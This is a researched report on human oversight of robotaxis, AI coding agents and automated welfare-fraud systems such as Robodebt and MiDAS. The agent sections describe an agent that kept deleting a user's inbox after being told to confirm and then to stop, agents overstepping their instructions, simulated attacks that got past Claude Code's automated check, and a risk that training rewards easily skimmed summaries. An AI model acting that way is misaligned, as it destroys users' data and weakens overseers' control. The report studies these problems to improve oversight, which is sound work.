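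The other companies' letters to Markey describe a similar division of work. In Motional's example, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends its proposed plan to an agent. The agent may approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car checks its surroundings again before it moves, and won't proceed if something is in the way. If the connection drops, the car stops or moves to a safe position. If the agent can't solve the problem, Motional can send someone to the scene.

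Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, told Markey that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. About half its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Each request goes to a free agent with the right certificate, who returns to the pool after answering, usually within seconds. Agents do not watch particular cars. For some requests they only have to say whether a passenger has left the car dirty, and for others they have to provide a path round an obstacle. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

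That comes to about 43 cars per agent, compared with the 25 or so trucks that a mine controller supervises. This staffing also limits how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, while Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend only about ten and a half seconds on each mile, enough for one 30-second answer every three miles or so. The actual time per mile must be lower, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

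Tesla gives its staff more power over the car. They can nudge it forwards or backwards, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a narrower tool, which moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph with the steering held at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo's staff had used the tool only in training.

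At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, a car travels 2.2 metres during half a second of delay. The limit keeps remote driving in the range where latency was easiest to handle in the simulator experiments, but it does not remove the danger to a pedestrian standing beside the car. In its letter, Tesla lists limits on speed, acceleration and connection quality, but does not say whether the car would still brake for that person by itself.

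### Delay, and the number nobody published

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected the companies' latency figures, some of them from follow-up correspondence. All are for one direction.

| Company | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
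| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

If the delay is the same both ways, using an agent in the Philippines adds about 200 milliseconds to a Waymo exchange that already takes several seconds. Markey's office treats the slower connection as a safety risk, but it is unlikely to matter when a car is waiting behind a parked van. Tesla's missing delay figures are more of a concern, because only Tesla's remote staff may drive the cars.

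All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo and May Mobility called the information commercially confidential. Waymo also argued that the public would learn little from the raw number of requests, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Waymo also withheld the share of sessions that changed the car's driving plan, which Markey had requested.

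Motional reported that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent in 2026. This suggests that its software got better at passing obstacles, but not that the cars need less help overall, because the share can fall while the total number of interactions rises.

Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies published data on whether agents make more mistakes late in a shift.

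### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

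An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet established why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The car was right to stop, but the human agent's advice led it to move. Under the override condition, the agent turned a right output into a wrong one, although nobody knows whether the car would have stayed put if the agent had not answered.

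Every company had assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard should work when the sensors can detect the danger, such as a cyclist in the path that an agent has drawn. It is much weaker when the car sends an agent a question of fact that its software cannot answer confidently. To check whether "No" was right, the car would have had to recognise the bus's signals by itself.

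A stricter rule might have prevented the error. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, since a few more seconds of waiting matters far less than hitting a child. The second agent would help most with lapses of attention, because two people looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

The agent in the Austin case worked in one of Waymo's American centres, so bringing all the work back to the United States would not have prevented this error. The location matters because much of the criticism of Waymo concerns its staff in the Philippines. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed, though the car was standing still. A single case cannot show which centre makes more mistakes, but Waymo already audits its agents' answers and could publish error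 rates for each centre.

The agent's mistake also explains only one of many similar violations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update the software that failed to keep them stopped for school buses. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. The people reviewing the fleet's record had seen the problem, but their correction was inadequate or incomplete.

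Remote staff have a clearer role after a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child who had run out from between two cars. The child had minor injuries. No remote worker could have braked in time, but someone still had to call the emergency services. An agent in Novi did so and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

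### When the traffic lights went out

In December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and the cars waited in the road while a backlog built up.

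As with the fan-out estimates, the average ratio of cars to agents does not show the risk of such a surge. If 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 140 requests a minute. Suppose 300 cars are crossing a district without power, and every minute each car reaches another junction with dead traffic lights and asks for confirmation. The backlog then grows by 160 requests in the first minute. It stops growing only because cars waiting for an answer cannot reach the next junction, and these waiting cars hold up traffic.

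Instead of paying for spare agents, Waymo could let a car cross a dark junction without confirmation when its software has information that the whole district has lost power. Agents would then monitor how the fleet performs rather than approve each crossing. This is sensible only if the cars handle dark junctions well on their own.

The blackout also shows why it is not always enough for a car to stop when it has no help. Stopping usually protects the passenger, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction may obstruct a fire engine. Cummings, who has advised NHTSA, argued in 2023 that cars which halt whenever they are uncertain can block roads and delay emergency crews. She also noted that San Francisco officials had questioned how well the companies' remote centres and roadside teams responded.

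### What the crash comparisons measure

Waymo told Markey that, by its own figures, its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas, over their first 127 million driverless miles. PhillyVoice's *Waymo won't offer a timeline on when it will go fully driverless* (2026) reports that recent findings by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit funded by insurers, also suggest that self-driving cars improve safety. It adds that the research is still limited and lacks common standards.

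The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling. The falling rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

Deaths are too rare to compare driverless vehicles with human drivers with much confidence. Waymo's letter gives a national toll of about 40,000 deaths a year, and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about 1.6 deaths over 127 million miles. A driverless fleet could have no deaths over that distance by luck, or two without being more dangerous than the average driver.

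These comparisons measure the whole service, so they can't show how much the remote staff contribute. A low crash rate could result from good software, good advice from remote staff, careful maintenance or the company's choice of roads and weather. No company has published results for similar cars running without remote help. Comparing trips that needed help with trips that didn't would be misleading, because cars signal for help in harder situations.

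Waymo could use its own logs to estimate how many errors its remote agents correct and how many they introduce. When a car resolves a question before the agent replies, the company could compare the agent's answer with what the car did, and both with what turned out to be right. For the remaining requests, engineers could replay the scene in simulation to see what the car would have done without an answer. The results would depend on how accurately the simulator reproduced other people's behaviour.

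Crash rates also miss failures that happen to hurt nobody. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that another Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar problems with construction zones. Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but that may not reassure road workers.

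### The companies and their critics

The industry argues that human drivers kill many people through distraction, fatigue and drinking, and that self-driving cars avoid these errors. Remote staff add context in unusual situations, but the car does not depend on them to avoid a collision. On this view, a slow or mistaken remote agent usually causes a delay rather than a death, and a company should not have to staff its control room as though every agent were driving.

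The NTSB's account of the Austin event weakens the second part of that argument. The agent did not operate the brakes, but a single wrong word was enough to send the car past the stop arms. Remote assistance may be much less sensitive to delay than remote driving, but it can still be safety-critical.

The computer engineer Phil Koopman is more concerned with how companies respond once they know about a fault. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers back in the cars or kept the cars away from buses, whose positions were available online. He also asks how anyone can trust the next announced repair after earlier repairs failed.

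In its defence, Waymo says its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its safety chief citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, while Waymo had at least two dozen. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. The raw totals cannot settle this because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. A proper comparison requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped school bus, which neither side reported.

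Koopman has the stronger argument about what to do in the meantime. Even if Waymo's cars were safer than average, the company knew when and where this fault occurred, and avoiding school buses for a few hours a day would have lost little of that safety benefit. A person with authority over the whole fleet could have made that decision in an afternoon, and it would probably have prevented more violations than better answers from remote agents.

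### Rules for remote staff

California's rules go furthest of the American rules described here. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that regulations adopted in 2026 set licensing, permit and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. Companies must give emergency crews a voice link with a 30-second response time and direct their cars out of an area within two minutes when officials order it cleared. Some provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others. The rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's operations, as it has since done on the freeways.

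Police in California can now send a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* describes SB 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese that, as introduced, would limit how many vehicles one remote operator could monitor. In October 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new rule that penalises companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

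A cap on vehicles per operator is easy to inspect, but it would be too strict for cars that rarely need help and too lax for cars that need it constantly. It would also do little to help during a blackout. A limit on how long a car may wait for a response, tested under a simulated surge in requests, would address the problem more directly. California's 30-second rule sets a similar limit, but for calls from emergency crews rather than requests from cars.

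Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance as of March 2026. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and can press for recalls. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, operates its purpose-built vehicles under an NHTSA exemption that includes conditions on training and reporting. Otherwise, the main guidance is a voluntary industry code from 2023. Waymo had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit its remote assistance against that code in 2025. An audit can confirm that training and procedures exist, but the number of wrong answers remote staff give would be a better measure of whether they work.

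Germany legislated for remote supervision earlier, in a 2021 act on autonomous driving that requires "technical supervision" by a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A separate ordinance has allowed trials of remote driving since December 2025, so German law treats remote supervision and remote driving as different jobs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses instead on the company, providing for licensed operators who are responsible for journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. That makes it harder to leave all the blame with one employee, as happened in the criminal case after the Tempe crash.

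## Usage logs and tests: people supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps it chooses itself, with tools such as email or a company's expense software. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes or needs help. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip might read a photo of each one, work out the amount and the vendor, and submit the claim. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent may ask whether to check the expenses policy before trying again.

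The user of an AI agent may face dozens of proposed actions in an hour while trying to do other work, whereas a remote robotaxi assistant answers one question at a time.

### More output than anyone can read

Most of the available data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, the user wrote a request and the agent worked until it stopped. On average, a request led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, and some led to more than 100 actions.

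At 240 words a minute, an average turn of 2,400 words takes ten minutes to read, and code takes longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually keeps three or four sessions going at once and checks in when needed. Four average turns would take that engineer 40 minutes to read.

Users also have to check decisions they did not make. Anthropic had a model sort the decisions in each session by who made them. The model attributed about 70 percent of the planning decisions to the user, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

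Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an AI agent is usually also its overseer. A hospital can have a colleague audit the result a doctor wants, but a programmer with a deadline loses time with every check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

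Approval prompts often give users little information to judge by. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains.

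### From approving to monitoring

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before running commands or changing files. Users could switch this off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that they did so more often as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions.

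Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with users moving from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience.

The rise in interruptions may not mean that users were monitoring the agent more closely. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but once they turn on automatic approval, they have to interrupt it instead. The reasons for interrupting were also mostly mundane. In 32 percent of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users caught or missed.

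Experienced users may also differ from beginners in other ways. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, and Anthropic notes that those who stay may attempt harder tasks.

Long turns and irreversible actions limit what monitoring can achieve. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent lasted over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

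Noticing a problem is sometimes not enough, because an agent may not follow instructions given in ordinary language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Agents can also stop and ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is uncertain but, like other forms of referral, doesn't catch errors the agent makes confidently.

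### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because a user who reads every prompt carefully would still approve 99 percent of them if 99 of every 100 proposed commands were harmless.

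Users were much more willing to disagree with plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts, and rejected 39 percent of them. This shows that people will push back when asked about what they want done. It does not show that they are better at spotting danger in plans, because a user may reject a plan simply to change it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. But if the agent meets an obstacle and improvises, it takes a step that was not in the plan the user approved.

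Approval also rises with practice when people review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people reviewing code changes written by agents, and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviewing experience. The changes did not get smaller over time. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They might have stopped looking closely or learned to recognise sound work.

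### One dangerous command

To measure how well people notice dangerous commands, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

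Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, which uses a second model to decide whether to allow each action. The published totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the older research on vigilance.

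The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the check. They refused only six of the 116 commands the check allowed, or about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but it would have meant asking a person about every action.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code. It commissioned the test and published the findings to explain why the automated check would become the default. It also reports that business customers who use the check submit about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic chose the commands, the comparison and what to publish, though this does not make the result wrong.

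The testers also worked in an environment that existed only for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A programmer connected to a live customer database has more reason to read a prompt. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the test was closer to normal work than the medical trials in which half the recommendations were wrong.

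Fatigue may not explain the whole decline from 17 to 5 percent. Someone who clicks quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the people who reached the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent despite being useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a separate evaluation on a sample of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions.

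No independent team appears to have repeated the test of 1,053 people. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11 percent of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside evaluation using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the check missed dangerous actions more often than Anthropic had reported.

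### What independent experiments found

People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting files.

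The published figures imply that the group with rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreaching actions. Case-by-case approval blocked about 20 percentage points more, and automated review about 14.5 percentage points more. The difference between those two is too small to show which was better.

Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. Their task was far easier than picking out one bad command among dozens of routine ones, so the two experiments are compatible. Together they suggest that people can judge an agent's actions when the prompts are few and understandable, though neither experiment varied those features separately.

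*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check an agent's finished work. The 36 participants used an agent to write short programs. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it had a fault that the supplied tests caught, and sometimes it had a fault that they missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so an employer would learn little by asking reviewers how confident they are. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Counting clicks and keystrokes may also mislead, because people who found the fault spent more of their time not typing, perhaps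 reading.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task whose tests had failed, but only one of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

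Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising AI agents erodes people's ability to do it. During a long session, people get tired and stop paying attention to what they approve. Over months, they lose the skill to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned that plant operators would, and beginners may never acquire it.

The paper also describes how tired users could make later versions of an agent harder to supervise. Companies often train and evaluate their systems partly on users' reactions. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would give the next users less reason to look closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this feedback loop as a possibility and report no new measurements.

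The evidence for declining attention is stronger than the evidence for lost skill. Anthropic's test and the reviewers' rising approval rates are both consistent with declining attention, though neither is conclusive. The paper's evidence for lost skill comes mainly from research into other uses of automation and from developers' own accounts.

Skill seems to matter to oversight. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rates are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the results suggest that greater familiarity with the agent will not make up for fading programming skills.

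Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose remedies for both the person's attention and their skill:

- The software could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's, or to say what evidence would change their minds.
- It could present related actions together, so that users review one complete piece of work instead of 20 fragments.
- Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI.
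- The person who approves an action should not be someone who benefits from its approval.
- Employers could plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them.

It is impractical for supervisors to record their own view first for every command, but they could do so for a plan or a finished program. Employers could also plant errors, which would let them identify wrong approvals that usage logs alone don't reveal. An employer could run its own version of Anthropic's test on staff doing their real jobs. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on the measure.

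One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Participants resolved 28 percent of hidden faults in the first half of the experiment. They then saw how their first three solutions had performed, and resolved 51 percent in the second half. Practice alone might explain the improvement, but so might the feedback, which most users of agents don't get.

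### Leaving most decisions to an automated check

The alternative is to stop asking people about routine actions. In auto mode, Claude Code carries out actions such as reading files without review, and an automated check examines actions that could do more damage. The check compares each of these actions with what the user asked for. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

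If an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, a user who reviews every action and catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones would answer 10,000 prompts and stop about three dangerous actions. An automated check that catches 83 percent and wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions would stop about 17 and raise about 40 false alarms. These rates come from different tests, so the calculation is only an illustration, but the check would have to perform far worse than reported for manual approval by a tired user to be the better choice.

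The 83 percent comes from Anthropic's evaluation of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The check missed 17 percent of them, but with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to tidy up a code change, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant and the check does not, so a useful prompt would ask, in words the user understands, whether they intended a particular consequence, instead of showing them a command.

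Evidence from real sessions also favours the check. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is less clear because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

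Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, setting rules in advance cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet people with rules approved overreaching actions more often than those who judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, which a "never" rule would have blocked without relying on anyone's attention.

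People can also oversee the check itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran simulated attacks against it and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these deliberately difficult cases fell from 12 to 7 percent. By studying failures, a few specialists improved the check for all later decisions, which thousands of users clicking "approve" could not have done.

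Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction and may not make agents safer. The company would benefit from having no such rule, but its argument is sound for long runs of routine commands. It is weaker for rare actions that nobody can reverse, where the delay is minor compared with the possible damage. A regulator could instead require companies to have outsiders plant dangerous actions and publish how many the person and the check together stop.

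## Inquiries and court cases: automated decisions about people's rights

Unlike a programmer who lets an AI agent run unchecked, someone claiming a benefit hasn't chosen to take the risk. The agency picks the software, and the claimant may first hear of it in a letter demanding money. Inquiries and courts have reconstructed in detail how three such systems worked. All three did great harm. Australia and Michigan had taken officials out of most individual decisions, but the Dutch tax authority had kept them involved.

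### Robodebt: an average treated as proof

Australian income support depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, but employers often reported earnings to the tax office for a whole year. Before 2015, a mismatch between the two records was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. This account is from the overview by Australia's Royal Commission, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

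The scheme that became known as Robodebt treated the mismatch as evidence of overpayment. Software prompted the recipient to explain it online. If the recipient did not reply, or the reply did not resolve the mismatch, the software spread the reported income evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt wherever a fortnight's share was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10 percent penalty.

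Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and truthfully declared no income for the other 13 fortnights. If her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, the software would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight and count that amount as undeclared income in every fortnight she was out of work.

Officials planned to apply this method to 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The department deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings up to five years back, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people had made contact.

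AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people during the online phase. Putting a clerk back would not have been enough, because staff who ran a manual version in 2015 also relied on the tax data when nobody replied, and averaging that data was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it. A clerk could have protected people only by obtaining their real pay records, and the scheme had been designed to avoid that work.

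Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official intentionally misled another department while it was helping to prepare the proposal for Cabinet, and that a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct and referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

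The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. SBS reports that some victims went hungry and some died by suicide. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in 2022 under an earlier settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is an average of A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 registered claimants. People who chose an individual assessment will not be paid until at least mid-2028.

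### MiDAS: silence counted as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees.

When the system found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used the post. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had knowingly committed fraud. The system, which had no means of judging intent, also recorded this finding when claimants chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they said the mistake was unintentional.

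The agency then demanded the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not respond to a questionnaire posted to her online account, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an overpayment of $7,095. If people did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and part of their wages. Many learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

Consultants had advised the agency to have examiners review the system's recommendations, though an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. They also urged it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. That reluctance was a human check, and the agency's new questionnaire and automatic rules gave staff little chance to act on it.

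The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reported the results for two groups in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

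Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an error rate of 93 percent. That figure still circulates, but it came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

The table does not show whether investigators halved the error rate, because it includes only people whom the agency penalised and omits anyone an investigator cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 flagged cases were wrong in both groups, and investigators upheld all 15 of the sound ones. To bring the error rate among the remaining findings down to 44 percent, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people. Either the investigators were very good or the cases that reached them were stronger to begin with, and the agency published nothing that would show which.

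The labels are also unreliable. Staff could decide a case by applying the same logic trees, so a person could be involved without the rule changing. In one claimant's file, the word "batch", which marked an automatic step, appeared beside each change of status, and the changes happened within seconds of one another, outside office hours. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the decision.

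In most of the reversed cases, people had not intended to commit fraud but still owed money because they had received payments they were not entitled to. Without a fraud finding, someone in Cahoo's position would owe $7,095 rather than five times as much.

Since August 2015, only trained staff have decided fraud cases, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Human decisions also contained errors. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed the agency's decision in 41 percent of cases. That figure covers more than fraud, and people often bring new evidence to a hearing, so it is not directly comparable with the other two figures.

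Michigan has since prohibited fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies, and by August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The agency's leaders did not face a jury. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reported that a divided federal appeals panel sharply criticised the system but ruled in the leaders' favour.

### The Dutch affair: officials who could not see the reasons

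The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials received the score without an explanation, so they started from a suspicion they could not test.

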